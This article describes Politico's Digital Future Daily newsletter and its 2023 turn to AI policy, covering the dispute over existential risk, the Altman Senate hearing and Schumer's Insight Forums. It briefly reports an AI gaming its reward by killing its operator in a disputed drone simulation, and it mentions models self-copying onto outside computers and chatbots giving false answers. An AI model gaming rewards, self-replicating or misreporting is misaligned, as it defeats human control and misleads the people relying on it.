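# Politico's Digital Future Daily and its turn to AI policy after ChatGPT, 2023

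## How the newsletter worked and how AI became its main subject

Politico, the American political news organisation, launched Digital Future Daily in April 2022 as a free afternoon newsletter about new technology and its effects on politics. Its main early subjects included crypto and the metaverse, a then-fashionable term for shared virtual worlds entered through headsets or screens. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent prose. It became the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. By spring 2023 the newsletter's writers were regularly leading editions with AI and what governments should do about it.

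### Launch and mission

Playbook, Politico's flagship morning email, told readers about Digital Future Daily on 5 April 2022. Lizza and Daniels (2022) reported in *Why Biden’s base is in distress* that Derek Robertson was returning to Politico to lead it. Ben Schreckinger would take over twice a week to write about crypto and the blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency ownership without a bank in charge. An advertisement further down the same email called Digital Future Daily "our morning technology newsletter, re-imagined", but it came out in the afternoon. An early edition, Robertson's *Politics in the metaverse* (2022), has a 4 p.m. timestamp. Politico also continued to publish a separate Morning Tech.

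The advertisement promised coverage of how new technology would "reshape civic and political life", and mentioned activism, fundraising, lobbying and legislation. By 2023 a standing tagline under each headline described the theme more grandly, as technology "upending the global economy and its power structures". Each email also linked to a mission statement. Neither the advertisement nor the tagline was limited to a particular technology, so the writers could change subjects without revising the newsletter's description.

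Politico's global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, called Steve Heuser the "architect" of Digital Future Daily in a 2022 staff memo published on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. In the memo, Reddy named Heuser, until then editor of Politico Magazine, as the organisation's first global technology editor and described the newsletter as a franchise that Politico meant to keep building.

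### One edition, part by part

Most of the 2023 editions that are still easy to find are copies of the emails on obscure blogs, rather than pages on Politico's site. The copies look faithful, because a passage from one of the interviews that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) quoted and credited to Politico matches the wording in the blog copy.

The edition of Thursday 18 May 2023, *The one big problem Washington faces on AI* (Robertson, 2023), is fairly typical. It opened with about 800 words on whether Congress was ready to regulate AI, two days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in the Senate. That lead item took up about two-thirds of the edition's journalism. Two shorter items followed. One reported that France's Constitutional Council had upheld a law allowing AI-powered cameras to watch crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The other covered a pessimistic report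 by Outlier Ventures, a London investment firm, on the prospects for "Web3", the hoped-for version of the internet in which users own their digital property through blockchains.

A "Tweet of the Day" followed these, from someone who had asked an AI tool when each state legislature was in session and found about a third of the answers wrong. Five reading links, under their own heading, and the team's email addresses came next. The links varied widely in subject. In Robertson's April 2022 edition, they ranged from memes in Ukraine's war effort to a new marketplace for NFTs, which are blockchain certificates of ownership for digital items. Three messages from the day's sponsor, the wireless trade group CTIA, and Politico's advertisements for its own events appeared between the parts.

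On Fridays, an interview called The Future in Five Questions replaced the lead. Each week a new guest answered the same questions, naming an underrated big idea, an overhyped technology and a book that had shaped their view of the future, then saying what government should be doing about technology and what had surprised them that year. The writers edited the answers for length and clarity and ran them with little commentary, so a Friday edition mostly records one guest's views. Shorter news items still followed the interview.

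Morning Tech was for paying subscribers who followed technology policy for a living, and the free newsletter openly borrowed from it. On 18 May Robertson quoted a policy analyst who had told Mallory Culhane, for that morning's Morning Tech, that existing regulators should handle AI sector by sector. The Paris item was based on Laura Kayali's reporting for Politico, and it also quoted an activist whom Matt Berg had interviewed for the previous day's Digital Future Daily. Other editions summarised paywalled stories and labelled them "for Pro subscribers". Much of each email therefore summarised the work of a large newsroom, and most of the original interviewing appeared in the lead item.

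The writer's name appears under an edition's headline, sometimes with a colleague credited for "help", and a short item may end with the name of whoever wrote it. Any other Politico journalist named in the text is a source. For instance, the 18 May lead cites a story about a House subcommittee's debate on generative AI, which Mohar Chatterjee and Rebecca Kern reported for Politico at large. Neither has a byline in the edition.

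### The writers and editors

Chatterjee was nonetheless one of the newsletter's three main AI reporters in 2023. The date she joined is undocumented, but her earliest traceable byline is from 28 April 2023, when her address was already on the team list. In *5 questions for Fairplay AI's Kareem Saleh* (Chatterjee, 2023), she interviewed the head of a company that checks lenders' algorithms for discrimination. Saleh thought finance, healthcare and employment already had rules that regulators could update for AI, but social media, education and criminal justice would probably need a new regulatory body.

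Chatterjee's next traceable interview, on 2 June, was the more technical *5 questions for MIT's Neil Thompson* (2023). Thompson argued that the public had missed a slowdown in computing. For decades, chips improved greatly without much extra spending. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, needs heavy extra spending to improve, and Thompson cited a cost of more than $100 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Thompson wanted government to spend ten or a hundred times more on finding out what should come after today's chips.

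In *5 questions for Rumman Chowdhury*, published on 7 July, Chatterjee (2023) interviewed an AI ethicist who was helping to organise a public test of AI systems. She also included an item on the new agreement for moving personal data between the European Union and the United States. Her name also appears at the end of a short item from 1 August about criminals who feed personal details bought from data brokers into language models to write convincing phishing emails. Her work for the newsletter ranged from discrimination to chips to privacy, and usually involved AI. She was still contributing a year later, when Robertson's *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (2024), published on 17 June, credited her with help.

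The change of subject is clearest in Schreckinger's work, since Politico had brought him in to cover crypto. *Inside the AI culture war* (Schreckinger, 2023), published on 15 May 2023 as Congress prepared for that week's hearings, led with the political quarrels over AI. *The case for more AI in politics* (Schreckinger, 2023), published on 1 August, was an interview with Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist who complained that AI companies were shutting legitimate campaigns out of their tools. It also showed that Meta's Llama 2 model would not make a case for voting for Donald Trump over Joe Biden or draft a fundraising email for Biden.

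Robertson contributed throughout, writing leads on other days and many of the short items under his colleagues' interviews. Heuser was on the team list all year. Benton Ives was listed in April and May but was gone by June. Nate Robson, Daniella Cheslow and Christine Mui had joined by 22 December, when Robertson (2023) published *The year in 5 questions*. The lists give no job titles, so they don't show who edited the AI coverage and who wrote for it.

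### From the metaverse to ChatGPT

The evidence for the period before ChatGPT is thin, consisting of one edition, Robertson's of 20 April 2022. It survives as a press clipping at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose analyst it quotes. The clipping doesn't include the newsletter's name, but the byline, the time of day and the closing "Future in Five Links" are all consistent with Digital Future Daily. The lead item was about whether political argument might be less poisonous in a virtual world, where a speaker can reach only the people within earshot. The second explained the fees of up to 47.5 percent that Meta planned to charge people selling goods in its virtual spaces, and the third was about the revival of an online game from 1986. The closest the edition came to AI was a link about bots that pose as human players in mobile games.

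Enthusiasts saw the two early beats as connected. Politico's *Build back dirtier* (2022), an issue of its Global Insider newsletter from the same month, pointed readers to Robertson on the connection: if a blockchain records who owns a virtual object, the owner doesn't depend on the company that runs the virtual world.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explained at the time that ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI had already built. What was new for most people was being able to talk to such a model. Axios (2022), a rival of Politico, led its Login newsletter of 5 December with the chatbot, within a week of its release. Six weeks later, in a Login edition from the World Economic Forum in Davos, Axios (2023) told readers to "forget crypto and blockchain" because everyone there was talking about AI. Politico's writers turned to AI along with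 the rest of the technology press and the people they covered.

It is not known exactly when the newsletter turned to AI. No editions from between April 2022 and 28 April 2023 have been found, so the first one about ChatGPT is unidentified. The change was well under way by 28 April, when Chatterjee introduced that day's interview as the close of a whole week on generative AI. The week's coverage ranged from songs imitating Drake and The Weeknd to language models in doctors' offices. The traceable editions up to the end of 2023 compare as follows.

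| Date | Writer | Lead subject | Sponsor shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | Robertson | Politics in the metaverse | None |
| 28 April 2023 | Chatterjee | Interview on discrimination by algorithms | None |
| 15 May 2023 | Schreckinger | AI and the culture war | CTIA |
| 18 May 2023 | Robertson | Congress and AI | CTIA |
| 2 June 2023 | Chatterjee | Interview on computing power and AI | None |
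| 7 July 2023 | Chatterjee | Interview with an AI ethicist | None |
| 1 August 2023 | Schreckinger | AI in election campaigns | None |
| 22 December 2023 | Robertson | The year's interviews, AI first | None |

Five of the seven leads from 2023 are directly about AI. The Thompson interview is about hardware, presented as important because of AI, and the December review opens with AI before turning to quantum computing and the power of large technology companies. But seven editions are only about 3 percent of a weekday newsletter's annual output, and five of them date from late April to early July, when Congress was holding its first big hearings on generative AI. The sample also isn't random, since anyone looking for AI coverage finds AI editions first. These editions show that AI often led the newsletter in 2023 and that all three main writers covered it, but they are too few and too selectively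 found to estimate AI's share of the year's leads. The single edition from 2022 is also too little to establish a baseline for the months before.

ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the change. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed the same month the chatbot came out, and crypto lost some of its influence in Washington. Robertson wrote in the 28 April edition that crypto might not be as "hot-button" an issue as it had been in the previous Congress.

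Even so, it kept a place lower down the page. That edition had items on a planned Senate bill about crypto advertising and the European Union's troubled plan for a digital euro. The Web3 report followed on 18 May. On 2 June Robertson covered a lawsuit over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The US Treasury had sanctioned it after North Korean hackers used it to launder money. That day's guest, Thompson, named blockchain as overhyped and wondered why most of its proposed uses wouldn't work better as an ordinary database. Neither crypto nor the metaverse got a heading in Robertson's year-end review.

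Five traceable editions from 2024 suggest a somewhat looser mix. *Judges to AI* (Schreckinger, 2024) led in January with what AI might do to the courts, and in June Robertson led with Trump's remarks about AI to the podcaster Logan Paul. But one Friday edition was still about blockchain. *5 questions for Chris Dixon* (Robertson, 2024) was an interview with a venture capitalist who had written a new book defending the technology, and the newsletter had already covered the book that Wednesday.

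### Sponsors

Some editions had a sponsor, whose name appeared beside the regular line at the top and whose messages appeared between parts of the text. CTIA's messages on 18 May 2023 urged Congress to restore the Federal Communications Commission's authority to auction radio spectrum and to release another 1,500 megahertz for 5G networks. The messages did not mention AI, and CTIA was evidently paying to reach the people who make spectrum policy.

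The later sponsors were more closely connected to the newsletter's main subject. Samsung sponsored Robertson's *5 questions for ITIF's Daniel Castro* (2024), an interview with a think-tank executive about current technology debates, and Meta sponsored the Dixon interview that April. Meta develops AI models, including the one whose refusals Schreckinger had reported the summer before, in an edition without a sponsor. There is no documented link between any sponsor and the AI coverage. The emails show who paid and what the advertisements said, but they can't rule out influence because they don't show how Politico's advertising staff and editors dealt with each other.

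### What became of it

The latest traceable edition, *5 questions for Vilas Dhar* (Robertson, 2024), is an interview with a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, published on 20 September 2024. On 16 September 2026, Politico announced Decoded, a technology policy operation drawing on nearly 50 journalists in several capitals, with a daily newsletter to start on 5 October. Roush (2026), in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, lists the newsletter's writers as Brendan Bordelon, Calder McHugh, Christine Mui and Sam Sutton. Mui was on Digital Future Daily's team list at the end of 2023. Roush does not mention Digital Future Daily, and whether Decoded replaced it or it had already closed is undocumented.

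## How it covered the dispute over AI's dangers

In the spring of 2023, people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued about which dangers mattered most. Some worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently remove humanity's control of its future. Others worried about present harms, which AI already causes or soon will, such as unfair screening of job applicants. Two public appeals, in March and May, brought the argument from research circles to the general press.

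### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the March appeal known as the pause letter. It asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). Labs could have kept selling and studying their existing models. The institute wanted the time used to build institutions, including dedicated AI regulators, a system for tracking the largest concentrations of computing power, and rules making developers liable for harm.

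Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and two days later the institute claimed more than 30,000. Few signatories came from the leading labs, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

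Many long-standing advocates of caution about AI also disliked the letter, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. Akhil's summary put bias and discrimination first among the harms AI was causing, but the proposed pause applied only to systems that nobody had built yet. No pause followed, but six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the organisers with making it more acceptable to voice deep fears about AI.

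The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the extinction statement on 30 May. Its signatories agreed, in a single 22-word sentence, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside threats like pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the sentence left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do it.

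That vagueness probably made it easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as signatories. A pause would have delayed the next models from all three of their labs. Bengio and Russell signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, but Meta's leaders did not. The centre also said in the release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, so neither organisation had asked anyone to ignore them.

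### How the newsletter handled the two appeals

No Digital Future Daily edition from 29 to 31 March can be traced, so it is unclear whether or when the newsletter first reported on the pause letter. Axios led its Login newsletter with the letter on 30 March and already described a split among AI's critics. Politico had at least been in touch with the organisers, since Akhil mentions its interview with Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, on five subjects from autonomous weapons to "climate futures". The five subjects would fit Digital Future Daily's five-question Friday interview, but Akhil doesn't say which Politico publication ran it.

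The editions of 30 May and 1 June are missing too. On 31 May, in *The expanding AI hall of shame*, Robertson (2023) gave the extinction statement half a sentence, calling it "yesterday's open letter" and quoting its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Robertson didn't name the Center for AI Safety or any signatory, and left out the word "extinction". Readers could have gathered the general idea from the first half of the sentence, which mentioned Altman warning Congress of "potential existential harms". Robertson's colleagues may have covered the statement properly on 30 May, when it came out, so the brief mention the next day doesn't prove neglect.

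Robertson gave the rest of the lead to AI mishaps that seemed "just as important to keep an eye on". A professor at Texas A&M University at Commerce had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote his students' essays, believed it when it said yes, and marked the whole class "incomplete". A lawyer had filed a federal court brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. A faked picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had briefly lowered the S&P 500 by a quarter of a percent. Robertson called it a video, although the Associated Press caption in the same email correctly called it an image. Each time, people caused the trouble by trusting AI output or passing it on. These harms were already happening, but they were of an embarrassing, newsworthy kind. Discrimination came up only in a passing remark about parole, hiring and lending.

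The remark came from Louis Rosenberg, whom Robertson introduced as a computer scientist with a recent paper on conversational AI. "You don't need a sentient AI to wreak havoc," Rosenberg told the newsletter, because people misusing current systems could do it. Robertson didn't mention that Rosenberg ran an AI company or had signed the pause letter, both of which appear in Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*. The signature was worth mentioning because critics accused the letter's supporters of neglecting present harms, yet one of those supporters gave the newsletter its best lines about them.

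Rosenberg appeared again in the 2 June edition, which Chatterjee led with the interview on computing power. The surviving copy, which lacks the day's reading links, does not mention the extinction statement. But Robertson wrote about a viral claim that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. He reported the Air Force's denial, which said that people had taken a colonel's words out of context, but still asked Rosenberg about the episode.

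Rosenberg explained that developers train an AI system by rewarding it for achieving goals. If they choose the reward badly, the system may earn it in a way nobody intended, such as by killing the operator. Developers can correct any failure that a simulation exposes, but Rosenberg doubted that anyone could find them all, and called this the alignment problem. This explanation is the best account of the technical worry behind existential risk in the newsletter's traceable editions from that spring, but Rosenberg spoke as if the simulated killing had really happened.

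Some journalism researchers thought the press was giving existential risk too much space. McKay (2023), in *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction*, cited an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that the media favoured existential risk over more ordinary problems such as AI's contribution to inequality. The 31 May edition doesn't fit that finding, but the 25 May edition seems to, at least from its headline. Berg and Chatterjee (2023), in *AI vs. Nukes*, interviewed Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who called AI "much more dangerous" than nuclear weapons.

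Moulton feared armies using AI and said nothing about AI escaping human control. Scientists had led a great effort to limit nuclear weapons, but he saw no comparable effort for AI, and China was investing heavily in it. He wanted a Geneva Convention on AI, but he had also encouraged the US service chiefs to "go fast on AI", which supporters of a pause would have seen as part of the danger. Berg and Chatterjee noted that the Pentagon had recently updated its policy on autonomous weapons, but they didn't ask Moulton how he would reconcile going fast with restraint.

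### "Inside the AI culture war"

The newsletter covered the dispute most fully in Schreckinger's lead story of 15 May, the day before Altman testified in the Senate. Schreckinger divided the people who had "thought most about" AI's risks into two feuding camps, one concerned with social justice and present harms, the other with existential risk. Members of the social justice camp complained that the others were absorbed in science fiction while AI contributed to unfair prison sentences. Members of the existential risk camp replied that their critics were putting a narrow set of issues ahead of human survival.

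Schreckinger then turned to researchers who thought the two sides had more in common than they admitted. Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, had written a paper on the divide in 2020 and wanted the two sides to engage more with each other. The researchers mainly argued that work on immediate problems such as bias would produce tools for dealing with existential risk later. Schreckinger gave no example, but a method for finding out why a model rejects certain job applicants might also help identify the goals of a far more capable system. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, saw no inherent trade-off between approaching AI cautiously and making it fair.

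That may be true of the research, but the camps could still compete for resources, since foundations have limited grant money and Senate hearings have limited time. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, addressed the politics more directly. He proposed uniting the camps against a "common enemy" by seeking more scrutiny of companies like Microsoft and Google. Two weeks later, executives from both companies signed the extinction statement, which probably made that alliance harder to build.

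Between these interviews, Schreckinger published gossip from at least two researchers, granting them anonymity so that they would talk frankly about academic politics. One said that people in the social justice camp often envied the other side's billionaire patrons and media coverage. She also found many existential risk researchers absurdly literal-minded, and said that asking one to turn off a light had led to a long fight about the costs and benefits. Another said his mental health had improved after he muted the loudest voices on Twitter, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns of extinction, and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who works on bias.

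Schreckinger's story presented the pause letter as a new source of resentment. He described it as a call for a "safety pause on AI research", which is much broader than what the institute requested, and reported the objection that it focused on long-term risks at the expense of discrimination. He named no critics and included no reply from the institute.

The edition covered Hinton's departure from Google in a similar way. He had left to warn about AI, and critics complained that he had not supported female colleagues, including Gebru, who raised concerns about bias years earlier. Hinton replied that Gebru's concerns "weren't as existentially serious". This exchange comes closer to the real disagreement than anything else in the edition. Hinton was ranking the dangers by how bad the worst outcome would be, and researchers of present harms reject that ranking because people are already being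 hurt.

### Whether the feud was sabotaging regulation

Schreckinger wrote that the feud "is sabotaging an effective AI response". This is a claim about governments, and the evidence comes entirely from researchers. The researchers do show that the quarrel was bitter, and Casper said the attention AI was getting "just turns the volume up on everything". But no legislator, official or congressional aide appears in the lead, and Schreckinger doesn't identify a bill that stalled or a rule that was weakened because experts disagreed.

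The sabotage claim is backed by an argument rather than evidence, namely that leaders who don't know what to worry about can't know what to do. That argument is weak where dangers share a remedy, and many of the proposals then in circulation would have addressed both present and future dangers. Audits and legal liability, which the pause letter's organisers wanted, are useful against a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous future model. Prunkl and Casper's case for common ground makes the sabotage claim harder to believe, since the more the two agendas overlap, the less a government needs to settle the dispute before acting.

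In the 31 May edition, Robertson quoted a Politico report, which Chatterjee had helped write, that gave a more ordinary explanation than quarrels among experts. It blamed the poor prospects of AI legislation before the 2024 election on "ongoing political divisions within Congress", which were divisions between the parties. The experts' quarrels may well have wasted some of Congress's time or given reluctant members an excuse, but Schreckinger's edition establishes only that the experts were quarrelling.

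### Age, race and social life

Schreckinger called the social justice camp "a younger, more diverse crowd" and reported that it saw the other side as "old, white and out of touch". He wrote that the existential risk researchers lived in a few college towns, such as Oxford and Berkeley, and often roomed with and dated one another. Many were effective altruists, whom he described as members of a "utilitarian movement sponsored by Sam Bankman-Fried", the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was a large donor, but the movement was older than FTX, and in May 2023 the association reflected badly on it. Schreckinger gave no figures for the age or race of either group.

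Some of this background is useful. A reader weighing an apparent consensus should know if the people who share it also share houses and funders, because their opinions are less independent than a head count suggests. Background can also affect which harms a researcher notices. But it doesn't establish whether developers will be able to control a system more capable than themselves, or how often screening software rejects qualified applicants.

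The edition has very little on those questions. Schreckinger said that both sides had "very persuasive points" but wrote more about their manners than about those points. The three researchers who spoke to the newsletter under their own names all wanted reconciliation. Yudkowsky and Gebru, who could have made the opposing cases in their strongest form, appear only as people whom someone else had muted or offended. A reader new to the subject would have learned that the camps disliked each other, but not enough to judge which was right.

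### Rumman Chowdhury on present harms

The Friday interview was better suited to letting one side explain its views. Chatterjee's guest on 7 July, Rumman Chowdhury, had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team and was helping organise the White House's exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants would try to make AI systems misbehave.

Chowdhury's underrated idea was to give a wider range of people a structured way to report problems with AI. At the time, someone who found a biased result might go viral, while companies took advice from well-known experts and friends of friends. Chowdhury recommended that the government provide money and legal protection for outside testers. Independent hackers had found serious flaws in technology before, and companies had threatened to sue them for using a product "inappropriately" or breaking copyright law. Chowdhury expected AI to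 need people like them, who worked for neither the companies nor the government. The proposal was specific enough for a congressional office to turn into a bill, and it would protect someone who found a catastrophic flaw just as well as someone who found a discriminatory one.

Existential risk never came up in the interview. Chowdhury thought large language models were "way overhyped" and compared the excitement to the chatbot craze of 2017, when companies had also rushed to invest. That view would make warnings of extinction seem less pressing, but Chowdhury didn't draw the connection, and Chatterjee kept to the standard questions and didn't ask about it. Asked about a formative book, Chowdhury chose Becky Chambers's *Monk & Robot* stories, in which robots become sentient, ask humans to leave them alone and go to live in the woods. Chatterjee could have followed up by asking why the robots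 in these stories were so much friendlier than the AI Hinton warned about.

### The Open Philanthropy fellows

In October Politico reported on who was paying for AI expertise in Washington, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report approvingly for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. According to Lazzaro, a 1970 law on exchanges of government personnel allowed nonprofits to pay for such posts.

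Politico's reporters described a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks" and critics who feared this would distract Congress from rules that would bind AI companies sooner. Many of the people they spoke to saw a conflict of interest. The staff placements were news because voters have a reason to care who pays the people advising on a bill, whatever those people believe.

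This framing is weak because it can make concern about existential risk look like nothing more than a lobbying position. Hinton had given up a job at Google to talk about the danger, and a funder's motives have no bearing on whether it is real. Politico could fairly say that it was reporting on influence and had no duty to settle the science. But a reporter who calls the influence harmful needs to show what it changed, and Lazzaro's account lists where the fellows worked without naming any provision that one of them altered.

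It also matters whether the policies associated with long-term risk would have let companies off. Blumenthal, one of the senators with a fellow, sat on the committee behind a plan to license AI, which sounds like a constraint on the industry. Opponents argued that licensing would entrench the biggest companies by shutting out smaller ones. McKay reported this criticism of Altman's proposals, and Robertson reported it of Microsoft's in the 25 May edition. If the opponents were right, fear of extinction and the leading labs' commercial interests could both be reasons to support the same law, without anyone being insincere.

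It is unknown whether Digital Future Daily carried the fellows story that October, but the newsletter had covered the subject by the following spring. *The AI safety fog of war* (2024), a May edition, says that nonprofits linked to AI companies "are staffing congressional offices" to make up for lawmakers' lack of technical education. It mentions OpenAI and Meta just before this. Lazzaro had connected Open Philanthropy with OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement.

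## How it covered Congress, from the Altman hearing to the AI Insight Forums

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, the day after Schreckinger's story on the feuding camps. Two days after the hearing, Robertson argued in Digital Future Daily's lead item that legislators were thinking about AI as if it were social media. Readers can check that description against the full transcript of the hearing.

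### What Altman proposed

Altman asked for regulation in his opening statement. He suggested that companies might need a licence and safety tests to develop or release models above a certain level of capability (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, later asked the witnesses what they would do as "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences. He would also test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto outside computers, and bring in auditors independent of both the company and the agency.

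Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which systems such a law should cover. Altman replied that the easiest rule would be to license any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a rule that listed capabilities, such as changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He said less capable models should face lighter rules so that start-ups and independent researchers could continue their work.

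Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for future systems rather than "what these models are capable of today". That is hard to reconcile with the example about beliefs. He had already told Senator Josh Hawley that existing models' power to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, cited early research in which opinionated chatbots changed their users' views. If persuasion triggers a licence, some models already on sale might need one. But Altman was speaking off the cuff and had offered to send Ossoff a more considered list.

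Altman wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI, and favoured a rule requiring generated images to be labelled. He also liked a suggestion from the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, for "nutrition labels" showing how accurate models were in tests, which would help customers decide whether to trust them.

Marcus supported a new agency and wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines before any wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought existing regulators could handle most of the oversight if Congress wrote rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections. None of the three fully supported the pause letter's six-month halt. Hawley described the letter as a moratorium on "any further AI development", much as Schreckinger had in the newsletter the day before. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected Hawley.

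### "The one big problem Washington faces on AI"

In the 18 May edition, Robertson argued that Congress was discussing "an entirely new technology" in a vocabulary developed for the privacy and safety problems of social media. When legislators took up the web in the early 1990s, he wrote, they couldn't have known they were preparing the ground for a fight over TikTok. He wondered what Congress was missing this time and collected the views of four policy experts.

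The main argument came from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation. He complained that people were borrowing ideas from the privacy debates of five years earlier and lumping general-purpose systems, which can be used for almost any task, together with software that had existed for a decade. That made it difficult even to define what a law should cover.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, whom Robertson quoted from Morning Tech, preferred existing regulators because of their "industry-specific knowledge". Hammond's point about general-purpose systems is a problem for this approach, because a single model can give medical advice, assess a loan application and write a campaign advertisement. Each regulator would be responsible for one use, and possibly none would be responsible for the model itself. Robertson quoted both experts but did not point out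 the conflict.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, agreed that existing agencies could punish discrimination in hiring or AI-driven financial fraud, but he thought a new agency would respond faster to unforeseen threats. He wanted to base the agency on a "duty of care", a principle from English common law under which a company must identify and reduce the harm its products might do. Robertson objected that the duty depends on foreseeing harm, and that developers can't always explain what happens inside their own systems. The objection is fair, but a regulator could still ask whether a company had tested its product carefully enough.

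Wheeler praised a bill that Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had reintroduced that day to create a commission for digital platforms. Welch had told the hearing that he wanted an agency for both social media and AI. That made the bill the edition's best example of the habit Robertson was criticising, but he presented it simply as one option.

Neil Chilson, of the philanthropic network Stand Together, was "puzzled by what problem people are trying to solve". He worried that a bad law would deprive consumers of AI's benefits and give China an advantage. Robertson used him to represent libertarians who would wait for a tangible risk to emerge. Marcus's testimony included a risk that had arguably already emerged, a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. Waiting also makes less sense for Altman's other example, a model that helps create a biological agent, because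 the first tangible evidence could be an outbreak.

Altman shared some of Chilson's worry. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman first said it might slow American companies so much that China or someone else would move ahead. Robertson's brief summary of the testimony mentions only Altman's openness to regulation.

### Testing the thesis against the hearing

Much in the transcript supports Robertson. At least nine of the thirteen senators who spoke used the words "social media". Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham asked about Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Alex Padilla worried that AI companies would neglect languages other than English, as social media companies had.

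Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and its draft directed voters to a made-up address. Altman replied that it was tempting to use the frame of social media, "but this is not social media". He explained that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change the result before it spreads. Marcus made the legal version of this point to Graham, distinguishing between reproducing content and generating it. Robertson used neither remark, although Altman's nearly summarized Robertson's own thesis.

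Senators often mentioned social media as a lesson about timing. Blumenthal and Chris Coons thought Congress had acted too late on it and didn't want to repeat the mistake, a view that doesn't depend on AI and social media working alike. Graham said he was trying to find out how AI was different. He modelled his proposed remedy on nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence.

Other questions had nothing to do with social media. Coons asked about constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Ossoff asked what a law should cover, which was almost exactly the question Hammond accused Washington of neglecting. Padilla, however, reminded viewers that autocorrect was AI too, the kind of lumping together that Hammond criticized.

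Robertson's thesis therefore describes the way many senators began better than the questions they went on to ask. Readers could not tell, because the lead quoted no senators. The lead also relied on Hammond for the details of Altman's licensing plan. In that account, the plan covered only highly sophisticated autonomous agents or AI that could design a new pathogen. This left out persuasion, the example closest to both social media and the products people were already using, and made the plan seem more remote from present harms than it was.

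### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, announced the AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings where senators could learn about AI from invited experts. He hosted them with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each forum had a theme, such as copyright or national security. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records the guests and what they said afterwards.

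Schumer justified the forums by saying that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up. The May hearing had shown some of the problems. Senators questioned the witnesses in seven-minute turns, Graham repeatedly cut Montgomery off, and Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn spent part of the morning on whose state had the better musicians. With no cameras in the room, senators would have less reason to perform, and executives could admit to doubts more easily. But Schumer could have held a longer, calmer discussion and still published a transcript.

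The first forum, on 13 September, drew more than 65 senators (Tech Policy Press, 2023). Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai attended alongside labour and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should regulate AI and told reporters that all of them raised a hand, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). This show of hands is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because supporters of anything from a voluntary label to a licensing agency could raise a hand.

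Some advocacy groups objected to the closed-door format and the number of technology executives. Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations on the guest list, Axios reported. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren were among the most vocal opponents in the Senate. Hawley stayed away and told reporters outside that "tech moguls" should not dictate the law, according to Communications Daily (2023).

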